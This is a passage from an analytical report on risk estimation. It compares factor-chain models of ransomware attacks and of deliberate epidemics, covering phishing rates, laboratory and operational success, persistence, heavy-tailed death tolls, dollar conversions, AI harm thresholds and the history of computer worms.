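Phishing is the best-measured step, because organisations test their own staff with harmless imitations. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) covers 192,840 simulated phishing emails that 19,341 employees received between 2016 and 2020. The employees clicked the link in 12.5 percent of the emails and reported 5.6 percent as suspicious. In the tests that let them enter a username and password, they did so 3 percent of the time. A modeller who counted a click as a success would therefore get a probability about four times higher than one who counted a stolen password.

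The same data show that repeated attempts on one person are not independent. Of the employees who clicked in one test, 20 percent clicked in the next, compared with 9 percent of those who had not. If clicks were independent, two emails to the same person would produce at least one click 23 percent of the time. At the measured rates they do so 21 percent of the time, because more of the second-round clicks come from people who had already clicked in the first. The true difference between cautious and careless employees may be larger, since clicking immediately opened a page of advice on spotting phishing.

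Other measurements are much lower. Verizon (2026), a telecoms company, found in its yearly study of data breaches that simulated attacks by phone call or text message had a 40 percent higher median click rate than those by email. Ozan Ucar, who runs the security company Keepnet, gives the medians from the same study as 2 percent for phones and 1.4 percent for email. The email figure is about a ninth of the 12.5 percent in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*. The two studies cover different employees and years, and a median can be well below an average if a lot of people click in a few of the tests. A modeller would still have to choose a value between 1.4 and 12.5 percent for this step, even though researchers can measure it directly.

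Phishing also plays no part in the ransomware scenario, where the attackers get in by exploiting a software flaw. Penetration tests, in which specialists attack an organisation with its permission, provide the closest thing to a measurement of the later steps. *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) covers 145 such tests by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. It gives a "success rate" for each method, such as 41 percent for getting in with a real user's account and 26 percent for phishing links.

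These figures probably show each method's share of all successes, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded, which is what a factor chain needs. The rates for all the methods of getting in add up to 100 percent, as do those for getting data out, which would be a strange coincidence if each rate were the share of attempts that worked. If the figures are shares of all successes, a method that worked in all ten attempts would have a lower "success rate" than one that worked in 50 of 1,000. The agency also warns, in *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments*, that the sample is too small to represent American organisations statistically.

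Reports by companies that investigate break-ins have the same limitation. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by its subsidiary Mandiant in 2025. In that report, 32 percent of intrusions began with an exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw in software. Verizon's figure is 31 percent, and Murray and colleagues used 29 percent for ransomware. These figures are close to one another, but they don't measure how often an exploit works. If 32 out of 100 intrusions began with an exploit, attackers might have tried 64 exploits or 32,000, so the success rate could be one in two or one in a thousand.

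Investigators also measure dwell time, the period between a break-in and its discovery. The median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who got IT jobs under false identities. An attacker with two weeks inside a network can retry a failed step, which supports fairly high probabilities of success for the later steps. But the figures exclude intruders whom the victim stopped at the first step, because they have no dwell time.

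### The missing failures

Failed cyberattacks are hard to count because criminals rarely publicise them and targets can't easily identify them. When a firewall blocks an exploit, it may log the attempt, but the company can't easily tell whether a criminal group had chosen it or a program was scanning the whole internet. Researchers now test AI systems on practice networks, where they can record every failure, but the results may not match those against real targets.

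Published counts of attempts don't supply the missing data on failures, because most seem to include every scan or phishing email. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried to work backwards from known successes. LockBit's 190 affiliates had about 2,500 victims over four years, or roughly three per affiliate per year. A similar calculation for another ransomware operation gives six. Two convicted LockBit affiliates had each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years. From this, Murray and colleagues conclude that one person carries out three or four successful attacks a year, so a group of ten carries out 30 to 40.

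But an affiliate can be a whole group, and elsewhere in the model they use the word in that sense. If the LockBit affiliates were groups, a group would have only three to six successes a year. Dividing each figure by the model's 200 attempts gives very different success probabilities:

| Reading of the records | Successes per group per year | Implied success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each affiliate is a group | 3 to 6 | 1.5% to 3% |
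| The model's own product | 13 | 6.4% |
| Each affiliate is one person | 30 to 40 | 15% to 20% |

The model's 6.4 percent lies between the two readings, so the records don't contradict it. But even if the number of attempts is exactly right, the records are also consistent with any success probability from about 1.5 to 20 percent.

### Laboratory success

The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about how likely a person would be to produce a known virus in a laboratory if nobody interfered. Some thought that even people with doctorates in laboratory biology would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online courses and other resources.

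Much of the dispute is about tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. People who think the lab work is difficult point out that new students need months to carry out procedures reliably, even under supervision. Those who think it is easier say that many of the standard examples date from the 1980s and 1990s, that procedures have become simpler since, and that some beginners learn much faster than others.

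When Righetti wrote his report, he knew of no public study that had measured how well non-experts do such work, though a laboratory trial published in 2026 has since tested novices. He compared three indirect estimates before choosing his own:

| Source | Skilled people | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of 12 experts, published in 2024 | 55% to 75% | 0% to 5% |
| Survey of biosecurity experts | about 11% | about 1% |
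| Error rates in other technical work | about 13% | about 0.02% |
| Righetti's estimate | 20% (5% to 50%) | 1% (0.1% to 4%) |

In the last three rows, "skilled people" are those with doctorates in laboratory biology and "novices" are those with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering. The panel considered "highly skilled" individuals, who may be better than the average holder of a doctorate. The survey figure also includes people who would give up after a month or two, which may be another reason it is so much lower than the panel's. Righetti treats the error rates from other work as highly uncertain. For everyone without a relevant degree, his detailed estimate is 0.05 percent, though his report's summary table has 0.1 percent.

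Small probabilities matter here because the groups are so large. Science and engineering graduates outnumber people with the relevant doctorates by more than 100 to 1. Multiplying the size of each group by its probability of success in the laboratory gives about 200,000 capable graduates and 30,000 capable doctorate holders, a ratio of about 7 to 1. If the true probability for graduates were 0.1 percent, the bottom of Righetti's range, only 20,000 of them would be capable, fewer than the 30,000 capable doctorate holders.

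### Operational success

Someone who could produce a virus under ideal conditions would still have to obtain materials, set up a place to work, avoid the police and release the virus. Righetti puts the chance of doing all of this at 65 percent for people with doctorates (range 40 to 100 percent) and 26 percent for everyone else (range 10 to 70 percent).

His main reference class is a database of attempts by terrorists and other non-state attackers to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He also looked at other crimes that require planning:

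| Reference class | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts in the weapons database | 263 of 581 | 45% |
| Attempts by individuals | 21 of 82 | 26% |
| Attempts to obtain biological weapons | 26 of 130 | 20% |
| Individuals seeking biological weapons | 10 of 48 | 21% |
| Plots against US presidents that at least injured the target | 2 of 32 | 6% |
| Sophisticated, high-value heists | 18 of 23 | 78% |

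The fourth row is the closest match. With only 48 cases, chance alone gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate of about 12 to 34 percent. The database probably also misses more failures than successes, because a terrorist who gave up after a few weeks is less likely to have been noticed. If it contained every success but only half of the failures, the true rate would be 10 out of 86, or 12 percent.

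Other problems bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Some people in the database failed because they lacked technical skill, and those failures are already included in the chain under laboratory success. Some sought closely monitored substances that are harder to get than ordinary laboratory equipment. The operational success rate in the chain should also apply only to people who can produce a virus, and they are likely to be more capable and determined than the average plotter. Several reviewers of a draft made this last point to Righetti, who agreed but added that the correction would be small if laboratory success were mostly luck.

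Righetti therefore raised his estimate for novices, but his report gives two different figures for the new estimate. It is 50 percent in the text, up from about 20, but 26 percent in the table beside it. The table's counts of capable people in the two less educated groups fit 50 percent, while its total of 89,000 fits 26 percent much better. Using 50 percent instead of 26 would raise the model's yearly probability of an epidemic by about a fifth. In a separate summary table, the estimates in this row are labelled as the share of people who would be caught or stopped. That must be an error, since it would make people with doctorates the most likely to be caught, and Righetti argues that they are better at overcoming the obstacles.

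Multiplying the probabilities of laboratory and operational success gives a 13 percent chance of succeeding at both for people with doctorates and 0.26 percent for science and engineering graduates. Righetti assumes that about one release in five would lead to an epidemic, which lowers these figures to 2.6 percent and 0.05 percent. The ransomware group's 6.4 percent is only about two and a half times the 2.6 percent for people with doctorates, and the two domains differ much more in how many times an attacker can try.

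### Trying again

The formula for finding at least one willing attacker among many also gives the chance of at least one success in many independent attempts. A method that works only 0.1 percent of the time is almost certain to work at least once against 5,000 targets:

**1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99%**

On average, it would work five times. The ransomware group, with a 6.4 percent chance of success per attempt, needs only 70 attempts for a 99 percent chance of at least one success. At 200 attempts a year, that takes about four months.

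The formula assumes that the targets are independent, which is not always true. Suppose a method has a 10 percent chance of working at all, for example because the software's maker may already have fixed the flaw. If it does work, it succeeds against 1 percent of targets. The average success probability is still 0.1 percent and the average number of successes is still five. But the chance of at least one success is now only 10 percent, because 90 percent of the time all 5,000 attempts fail. Criminals can partly get around this by switching to another method.

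A failed attempt also does little harm to a ransomware group. Murray and colleagues assume that half of a group's attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and the rest take ten days and may succeed. An attempt therefore takes a little over four working days on average. The group can use the same tools against the next victim, and a company that blocks an attack will rarely find out who was behind it.

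A biological attempt takes months, and most people would give up before they succeeded. Righetti estimates what share of those who put in at least one month of effort would continue for longer:

| Length of effort | Righetti's estimate | Past plots | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% (20% to 60%) | 46% to 58% | about 35% |
| 6 months | 16% (7% to 40%) | 37% to 64% | about 15% |
| 12 months | 8% (2% to 30%) | 5% to 45% | about 5% |
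| 24 months | 4% (1% to 20%) | 5% to 25% | about 1% |

The share of would-be attackers still trying after *t* months is close to 1/*t*, so it roughly halves each time the period doubles. On this pattern, half stop within two months, and the average effort lasts about four months if no one continues for more than two years.

Rose Hadshar estimated the figures in the column for past plots from public reports of how long bomb plots and biological cases had taken to plan. Righetti's estimates are closer to the survey than to these cases, and for three of the four periods they fall below the range the cases suggest. He may be right to go lower, since plots abandoned early are less likely to become public. The survey respondents may also have expected the difficulty of making a biological weapon to put people off. Aum Shinrikyo had far more people and money than a lone attacker, but it failed several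 times to produce biological agents and then turned to the nerve gas sarin.

Suppose that one serious try at producing a virus takes three months. A third of attackers would complete one try, a sixth would complete two, and 4 percent would complete eight. The average is about 0.9 tries per attacker, compared with 200 a year for a ransomware group. Even if a try took only one month, the average over two years would be about four.

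Biological retries are not independent either, because the same person makes them with the same gaps in knowledge, though people also learn as they practice. In the survey, the median estimate of a science or engineering graduate's chance of laboratory success was 0.8 percent after three months, 3.5 percent after six and 7 percent after a year. If every attempt had the same chance of success, doubling the time would roughly double these small probabilities. The estimate more than quadruples between three and six months, which suggests that respondents expected people to improve with practice.

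Combining these probabilities with Righetti's estimates of persistence shows where the overall 1 percent for graduates comes from. About 16 percent stop between three and six months, 8 percent stop between six months and a year, and another 8 percent go on for longer. Leaving out the small chance of success for those who stop earlier, the calculation is

**0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 1%**

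Righetti calculates that people who persist for at least a year account for 63 percent of the successes, and those who persist for at least six months account for 85 percent. An error in the estimated share of people who would persist for a year therefore causes an error nearly as large in the estimate of laboratory success. Righetti's range for that share is 2 to 30 percent.

Retries also change what a lower success probability would achieve. If better company security halved the ransomware group's chance of success on each attempt to 3.2 percent, expected harm would fall by half, but the group would still succeed about six times a year. Halving a lone biological attacker's chance of success would also halve expected harm, but by halving the chance of an epidemic.

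## How much damage a success does and how rare catastrophes dominate the average

Severity is the last factor in both chains. Ransomware groups succeed so often that one year of records contains many losses to average. In the biological model, the average death toll has to be estimated from natural pandemics, and a few very large ones account for most of it.

### What victims report losing

Victims told the FBI's complaint center that they lost $20.877 billion in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this, or 85 percent. Complaints rose by only 17 percent, so the average loss per complaint rose from about $19,300 to $20,700.

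That average hides large differences between crimes. The table below combines figures from Help Net Security, Security Point Break and CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades a company to send money to the wrong account.

| Crime | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
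|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | over $3 billion | about $121,000 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | about $118,000 |
| Data breaches | nearly 4,000 | over $435 million | about $110,000 |
| Credit card and check fraud | 18,744 | over $282 million | about $15,000 |
| Ransomware | over 3,600 | $32.3 million | about $9,000 |

Ransomware appears to be the least damaging crime in the table, which is hard to believe. Security Point Break reports that the FBI warns its ransomware figure is often too low, because many victims leave out downtime, lost business and repair costs. In the ransomware model, these costs make up $650,000 of the $815,000 that an average attack costs. But they cannot explain the whole gap, because the ransom alone averages $165,000 per successful attack in the model, about 18 times the total loss per victim in the FBI's figures. Some victims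 may have filed a complaint before deciding whether to pay, and the companies with the largest losses may not have filed at all. Insurance claims would include more of the costs, but only for insured companies and only up to the policy limit.

Even when a theft is well documented, the damage can be measured before or after some of the money is frozen. In about 3,900 cases of financial fraud, criminals tried to steal $1.16 billion, and an FBI team froze $679 million before the criminals could withdraw it. The average theft was about $300,000 before the freeze and $120,000 after it. A modeller who used the $300,000 figure would have to leave out the FBI's intervention elsewhere in the chain, while one who used $120,000 would have to assume that the FBI will keep recovering the same share.

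Ransom payments leave better records than other losses, because criminals usually demand cryptocurrency and investigators can trace it. Murray and colleagues report that attackers using LockBit carried out about 1,700 attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023 and collected $91 million, an average of about $53,000 per attack. The model's average ransom is three times as high. However, LockBit's victims included companies of all sizes, and one convicted affiliate extorted $1.9 million in at least 12 attacks, an average of at most about $158,000 per attack.

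After police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, its average payout fell to about $30,000 that year and about $5,000 in 2025. This does not show that ransomware payouts fell in general, because LockBit's most skilled affiliates may have moved to other operations. But an estimate based on one group's payments can be wrong by a factor of ten within two years.

Some published averages are hard to interpret. For companies of the size in the scenario, Murray and colleagues cite an industry survey in which the average ransom demand was $109,000 and the average payment was $330,000. Victims are unlikely to pay three times what criminals demand, so the two averages may cover different victims, or one may be a median and the other a mean. A few very large payments can raise the mean far above the median, so comparing a median demand with a mean payment would produce this kind of gap.

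### Why global totals are unreliable

Estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Nobody records the losses of every victim in every country, so researchers have to estimate the global total by scaling up a smaller one.

Suppose that someone starts with the FBI's $20.9 billion and assumes that half of American losses go unreported and that half of the world's losses occur in the United States. The worldwide total is then

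**$20.9 billion × 2 × 2 ≈ $84 billion**

Someone else might assume that victims report only a fifth of losses, that the United States accounts for a third of the total, and that indirect costs are as large as the direct ones. The result is more than seven times higher:

**$20.9 billion × 5 × 3 × 2 ≈ $627 billion**

None of these assumptions is absurd, and no records exist that could rule out either set.

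Surveys avoid the problem of unreported crime but measure large losses poorly. The British government's survey covers about 2,000 businesses out of 1.4 million, so each answer represents about 700 businesses. If one company reports a loss of £10 million, the national estimate rises by £7 billion. If that company misplaced a decimal point and really lost £1 million, the estimate is £6.3 billion too high. Errors in the other direction cannot cancel this out, because no company can report a loss below zero. If the sample includes none of the few companies with enormous losses, the estimate will be far too low.

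### When one event decides the average

A distribution has a heavy tail if a few extreme events make up much of the total. Righetti gave his reviewers a simple example. Suppose that half of all epidemics kill 10,000 people, 40 percent kill 100,000 and 10 percent kill 10 million. The average is

**0.5 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 10,000,000 = 1,045,000 deaths**

The worst tenth of epidemics accounts for 96 percent of the average death toll. (Righetti gives the average as 1.4 million and the share as two-thirds, but those figures don't follow from his numbers.) An observer who saw ten such epidemics would have a 35 percent chance of seeing none of the worst kind. In that case, the observer would probably underestimate the average by a factor of about 20, because the other epidemics average only 50,000 deaths.

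Researchers often describe heavy tails with the Pareto distribution. For events above some minimum size *x_min*, the probability that an event is larger than *x* is

**P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α**

where α is called the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, events that are at least ten times as large are a hundred times rarer. If α is 1, they are only ten times rarer. The average size is

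**mean = α × x_min / (α − 1)**

as long as α is greater than 1. The table gives the average for epidemics with a minimum of 10,000 deaths.

| Tail exponent α | Average deaths |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 |
| 1.5 | 30,000 |
| 1.1 | 110,000 |
| 1.01 | 1,010,000 |
| 1 or less | Infinite |

When α is 1, epidemics that kill 1 to 10 million people are ten times rarer than those that kill 100,000 to 1 million, but they are also ten times deadlier. The two groups therefore add the same amount to the average, and so does each tenfold larger group. Since the formula has no largest event, the sum grows without limit. When α is below 1, each group adds more than the one before.

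An epidemic cannot kill more people than there are, so the true average is finite. It depends heavily, however, on the largest death toll that the modeller allows. Take α = 0.5 as an illustration, and suppose that every epidemic that would exceed a maximum *M* kills exactly *M* people. The average is then

**2 × √(x_min × M) − x_min**

The average number of deaths per epidemic is about 620,000 if the maximum is 10 million, 2 million if the maximum is 100 million, and 6.3 million if the maximum is a billion. With a maximum of 100 million, one epidemic in a hundred reaches the maximum, and those epidemics account for half of the average.

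More data would help less than one might expect, because the observed average tends to rise as the record gets longer. With α = 0.5, the largest of ten epidemics typically kills about a million people, which adds 100,000 to the average of the ten. The largest of a hundred typically kills about 100 million, which adds a million to the average of the hundred. Even a long record without a disaster is therefore weak evidence of how bad the next epidemic could be.

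Ransomware against small companies has less of this problem, because a company with revenue of $10 million to $50 million has a limited amount to lose. By restricting the scenario to such companies, Murray and colleagues also limited the tail. In their model, the top of the range for recovery costs is only five times the bottom, and much of the uncertainty about the total comes from the number of groups. Extortion in general has a longer tail. Five of the ten largest ransom demands on record came from LockBit attackers and were for tens of millions of dollars. If a single American victim had paid $20 million, that would have been more than a fifth of the $91 million that LockBit's attackers collected in the United States. Worms such as WannaCry and NotPetya are not limited in this way, because a single release can damage thousands of companies.

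### Whether a release becomes an epidemic

The biological model divides the damage from a release into escalation (the chance that the virus kills at least 10,000 people) and the number of deaths if that happens.

Righetti puts escalation at 20 percent, with a range of 10 to 40 percent, and bases this on three rough estimates. He gives a 40 percent chance that the known viruses include any that could cause an epidemic today, a 50 percent chance that the attacker would choose the right one, and an 80 percent chance that it would then spread despite quarantines and other measures:

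**0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 16%**

He rounds this to 20 percent, which raises the final result by a quarter.

The first of the three estimates, unlike the others, concerns a fact that is the same for every attacker, namely whether a suitable virus is known. If one is known, the chance of escalation is 0.50 × 0.80, or 40 percent. If none is, the chance is close to zero, however many people try. Righetti's numbers make the second case more likely, yet his range goes no lower than 10 percent. The average doesn't match the chance in either case, but it is still a reasonable input for calculating expected deaths.

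Biosecurity experts and superforecasters were similarly split when Righetti and his colleagues asked them whether such a virus exists. Their answers formed two clusters, one high and one low. Some respondents misunderstood the question. A few who were more than 95 percent sure gave COVID-19 as proof, but it would not necessarily cause another pandemic now that people have some immunity. Righetti gave the survey little weight and relied mainly on private conversations with experts. He also left out some of his reasoning because it could help an attacker, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

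Natural pandemics provide very little evidence about how often releases escalate, because historians record the diseases that spread widely, but nobody keeps a full list of viruses that infected a few people and died out. Estimating the share that escalate would require counts of both. The same problem arises with computer break-ins.

Laboratory accidents are closer to a deliberate release, and one of Righetti's reviewers noted that most of them spread very little. But researchers believe that the 1977 influenza pandemic began with either a laboratory accident or a failed vaccine trial. A single disputed case can show that escalation is possible, but it is not enough to tell whether the probability is 5 percent or 40 percent. Experiments cannot settle the probability either, because scientists cannot yet predict from animal studies exactly how well a virus would spread among people.

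The model also uses the same probability for all three groups of attackers. The experts and superforecasters who reviewed it thought the probability should vary with training. One reviewer expected that people with doctorates in molecular biology could cause a hundred to a thousand times as much harm as people with bachelor's degrees in science. If so, the attackers most likely to succeed would also do the most damage, and simply multiplying success by severity would understate the harm.

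### How many people an epidemic kills

Once an epidemic has begun, its cause may matter less, and researchers have centuries of data on natural epidemics. Righetti draws on three studies of them. Marani and colleagues (2021) examined epidemics since 1600 and found that their severity follows a Pareto distribution, with an average of 2.2 million deaths a year. Glennerster and colleagues (2023) lowered that average to 1.5 million by using only modern data and excluding the part of the tail that reaches a billion deaths. Fan and colleagues (2016) estimated that the influenza pandemics of the 20th century caused about 20 million deaths per pandemic.

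The first two averages are in deaths per year, but the model's input is total deaths per epidemic. Righetti assumes that an epidemic lasts two years, which gives 4.4 million and 3 million deaths. The conversion can make a large difference. Marani and colleagues recorded 2.5 million COVID-19 deaths in the pandemic's first 72 weeks, but the pandemic led to about 20 million excess deaths over three years. The difference comes partly from the longer period and partly from deaths that no one had attributed to the disease.

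The rarest, deadliest epidemics affect the average even more than the conversion does. Leaving aside the study by Fan and colleagues, most of the methods Righetti compared give an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. If he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the average therefore seems to come from a kind of event that has happened at most once or twice since 1600. The estimate for those events depends more on the curve researchers fit to smaller epidemics than on direct observation.

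The curve may not apply to attacks, for several reasons. Older epidemics struck populations without modern medicine, which is an argument for using only recent data. Forecasters in Righetti's survey, especially the subject-matter experts, thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths was far less likely than the historical data implied. He suggests they may think such a virus would be much harder to create on purpose. Attackers might also choose a virus because it is easy to make, even if it is not especially deadly. But they would be trying to cause harm, so the mildest outcomes should be less common than in nature. One reviewer added that scientists could develop a vaccine faster if they knew the virus's genetic sequence from the start.

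Righetti settles on an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The average is much higher than the typical outcome. If the range is the 5th to the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors, the median is the square root of the product of the two ends:

**√(100,000 × 10,000,000) = 1,000,000 deaths**

The mean of the same distribution is about 2.7 million, close to the 2.5 million in the model. Half of all epidemics would kill fewer than a million people, and the larger ones would pull up the average.

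Both ends of the range are questionable. The top is half of COVID-19's death toll, so only about one epidemic in 60 would be as deadly as COVID-19. The bottom is 100,000 deaths, ten times the model's minimum for an epidemic, so only 5 percent of epidemics would kill fewer people than that. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5, 68 percent would. Lowering the bottom would reduce the average and raising the top would increase it, so the two errors at least partly cancel, though whether they cancel completely depends on the tail of the distribution.

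### Averaging the casualties of past attacks

A simpler method is to base severity on past attacks. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) estimates the probability that an AI model's instructions for making a weapon will work, then multiplies it by the average number of casualties (deaths and injuries) in past attacks with the same agent.

| Agent | Major events since 1975 | Deaths | Injuries | Average casualties per event |
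|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 6 | at least 81 | at least 217 | 49.6 |
| Ricin | at least 20 | 6 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Sarin | 5 | at least 1,875 | at least 9,700 | 2,315 |

For a small, freely available AI model with weakened safeguards, Kim and Potluri estimated a success probability of 0.82 percent for sarin and 1.18 percent for anthrax. The expected casualties per incident are then about 19 for sarin and 0.6 for anthrax. Sarin therefore has the highest score, even though it is a chemical agent and they present the method as a measure of biological risk.

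The average for sarin comes from only five events, which may have little in common with the attacks the score is meant to predict. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks in the 1990s killed about 20 people, so nearly all of the 1,875 deaths must have other causes, most likely attacks by governments with far more sarin than an untrained individual could make. If so, the score uses deaths from government attacks to estimate the harm a beginner could do.

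To get a yearly figure, Kim and Potluri multiply by 30, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, which gives 568 casualties a year for sarin. This in effect assumes that every mass murderer would attempt a sarin attack instead. There were five major attacks in about 50 years, or one every ten years, so the assumed rate is 300 times the historical rate. Some attempts fail and never become major attacks, but failures probably explain at most a small part of that difference.

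Kim and Potluri describe their scores as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the method may still be useful for comparing one AI model with another. It cannot be applied to the scenario in Righetti's model, because there are no past attacks of that kind to average. Even for anthrax and sarin, a fixed average does not account for the possibility of an attack much worse than any so far.

### The biological baseline, multiplied out

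With estimates for all six factors, we can work through the biological chain the same way as the ransomware chain. The first step is to find the expected number of releases per year in each group.

| Group | People × laboratory success × operational success | People able to carry out a release | Rate of attempts per million a year | Releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 × 20% × 65% | 19,500 | 0.3 | 0.0059 |
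| Bachelor's degrees in science and engineering | 20 million × 1% × 26% | 52,000 | 0.03 | 0.0016 |
| Others | 200 million × 0.05% × 26% | 26,000 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

The total is about 0.0077 releases a year, or one every 130 years. Multiplying by escalation and deaths gives

**0.0077 × 20% ≈ 0.15% chance of an epidemic per year**

**0.15% × 2.5 million ≈ 3,800 deaths per year**

An epidemic would occur about once every 650 years.

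Righetti's headline figure is 2,000 deaths a year, with a range of 146 to 35,000. It is the median of 100,000 Monte Carlo simulation runs. In his summary, he calls it "expected deaths", but expected harm is a mean, and the mean of such a lopsided distribution is much higher than its median.

For a lognormal distribution, the range is enough to calculate how much higher:

**σ = ln(35,000 / 146) / 3.29 ≈ 1.67**

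**mean / median = e^(σ²/2) ≈ 4**

Here σ measures the spread on a logarithmic scale, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The mean is therefore about 8,000 deaths a year.

A second calculation gives nearly the same answer. Righetti's range for the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 percent, which implies a mean of about 0.35 percent, more than twice the median of 0.15 percent. Multiplying that mean by 2.5 million deaths gives about 8,600 expected deaths a year.

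The same baseline thus produces four figures, each of which answers a different question:

| Deaths per year | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | What happens in more than 99 years out of 100 |
| 2,000 | The middle result of the simulation |
| 3,800 | The average if every best guess is exactly right |
| 8,000 to 9,000 | The average once uncertainty about the guesses is included |

The last figure fits the definition of expected harm, but it is the least certain. For a lognormal distribution this wide, about half of the mean comes from the top 5 percent of results, where the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Someone who thinks 35,000 deaths a year is near the worst plausible value would calculate a much lower mean but the same median.

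The 11 people who reviewed the model also had a median estimate of 2,000 deaths a year, which Righetti takes as broad agreement with his own. But their range was wider, from 100 to 68,000. A lognormal distribution with that range has a mean about seven times its median, or roughly 14,000 deaths a year. The reviewers' expected harm is therefore almost twice Righetti's, even though the medians are the same.

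### Converting deaths to dollars

Comparing an epidemic with a cyberattack requires a common unit. Governments often use the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $87.50 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death. Righetti uses $8.75 million, which follows US government guidance, adjusted for inflation.

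At $8.75 million per death, 12,000 deaths amount to $105 billion in harm. Righetti rounds this to $100 billion, his estimate of the yearly harm that a more capable AI system would add. The biological baseline of 2,000 deaths amounts to $17.5 billion a year, and a mean of 8,600 deaths amounts to about $75 billion.

The choice of value per death is partly ethical. Righetti's appendix lists several alternatives, from $1.3 million to about $7 million before inflation. The lower values reflect that most people in the world have much lower incomes than Americans. He labels $3 million as "preferred", although he uses $8.75 million in his results. At $3 million each, 12,000 deaths would come to $36 billion.

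Deaths are not the only cost of an epidemic. Righetti estimates that each death in an average pandemic goes along with about $570,000 in economic damage, which would add 7 percent to the total. An epidemic with 2.5 million deaths would then cost about $23 trillion. (One passage in his appendix values the deaths alone at $9 trillion, but at $8.75 million each they come to $22 trillion.)

The cyber model counts only money, so it leaves out deaths. Under the conversion, one death is equivalent to the damage from about 11 ransomware attacks on small companies. If one attack in 11 led to a death, for example because a clinic could not treat a patient in time, the expected harm would double. At one death in a thousand attacks, it would rise by about 1 percent. Attacks on ordinary businesses are unlikely to cause deaths at close to the first rate, but a model of attacks on hospitals would need to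 include an estimate of the death rate.

The resulting dollar amounts still do not measure quite the same thing. The ransomware baseline of $102 million a year includes about $20 million in ransoms, which pass from victims to criminals, while the value of a statistical life represents a loss from which no one gains.

### Where thresholds are set

Lawmakers and AI companies define catastrophic harm by deaths and financial damage. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm", which Righetti gives as $100 billion.

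A damage threshold for single incidents affects the two domains very differently. The average ransomware attack in the model would have to be more than 1,000 times as damaging to reach $1 billion. Even if such attacks together cost the world tens of billions of dollars a year, no single one would qualify. Every epidemic in the biological model would pass California's threshold, since the smallest kills 10,000 people. For epidemics, the only question left is how likely the harm has to be before someone must act.

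Righetti compares OpenAI's $100 billion figure with expected harm per year, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. This lets him compare common and rare harms, but the result depends on every uncertain factor in the chain. Valuing each death at $8.75 million, he estimates baseline harm at between $1.3 billion and $306 billion a year. The median is well below OpenAI's figure and the mean is about three-quarters of it, but the top of the range is three times as high.

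*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes involve debatable assumptions and tend to produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. It recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety and using qualitative assessments alongside the numbers. Even a tenfold margin, which would lower the threshold to $10 billion a year, would leave it inside the range for the biological baseline.

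## Computer worms, a cyber harm with too few cases to count

The evidence for the ransomware and epidemic models could differ because ransomware involves computers and epidemics involve biology, or because ransomware attacks are common while the epidemics being modeled are rare and extreme. Computer worms help separate these explanations because they are cyberattacks, but they are now rare and could do enormous damage.

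A worm copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attacker does not have to break into each one. GovAI's worm report covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many computers, and it counts only economic damage. John Halstead wrote it with Luca Righetti, who also wrote the biological model.

### Thirteen worms in six years, then four in nineteen

GovAI takes its history of worms from a dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. The dataset covers cyberattacks that hit many companies and, according to at least one public source, caused more than $800 million in damage. Of its 17 worms, 13 appeared between 1999 and 2004, two in 2007–2008, and two in 2017. Individual hackers wrote, or probably wrote, eight of the first 13. One of these, ILOVEYOU, infected about 50 million computers in 2000.

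Most of the early worms spread by email and needed someone to open an attachment. In 2003 Microsoft introduced email filtering and regular security updates, partly in response to worms. After it changed the update settings of Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with an up-to-date system rose from 5 to 90 percent. GovAI concludes that individuals stopped releasing large worms because they were no longer able to, rather than because they had lost interest.

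The two worms of 2017 followed an unusual leak. That April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed in secret. Within about two months, North Korea had used them in WannaCry and Russia had used them in NotPetya. WannaCry encrypted files on some 230,000 computers and demanded a ransom. Russia meant NotPetya to hurt Ukraine, but it also spread to foreign companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and infected about 670,000 computers in all.

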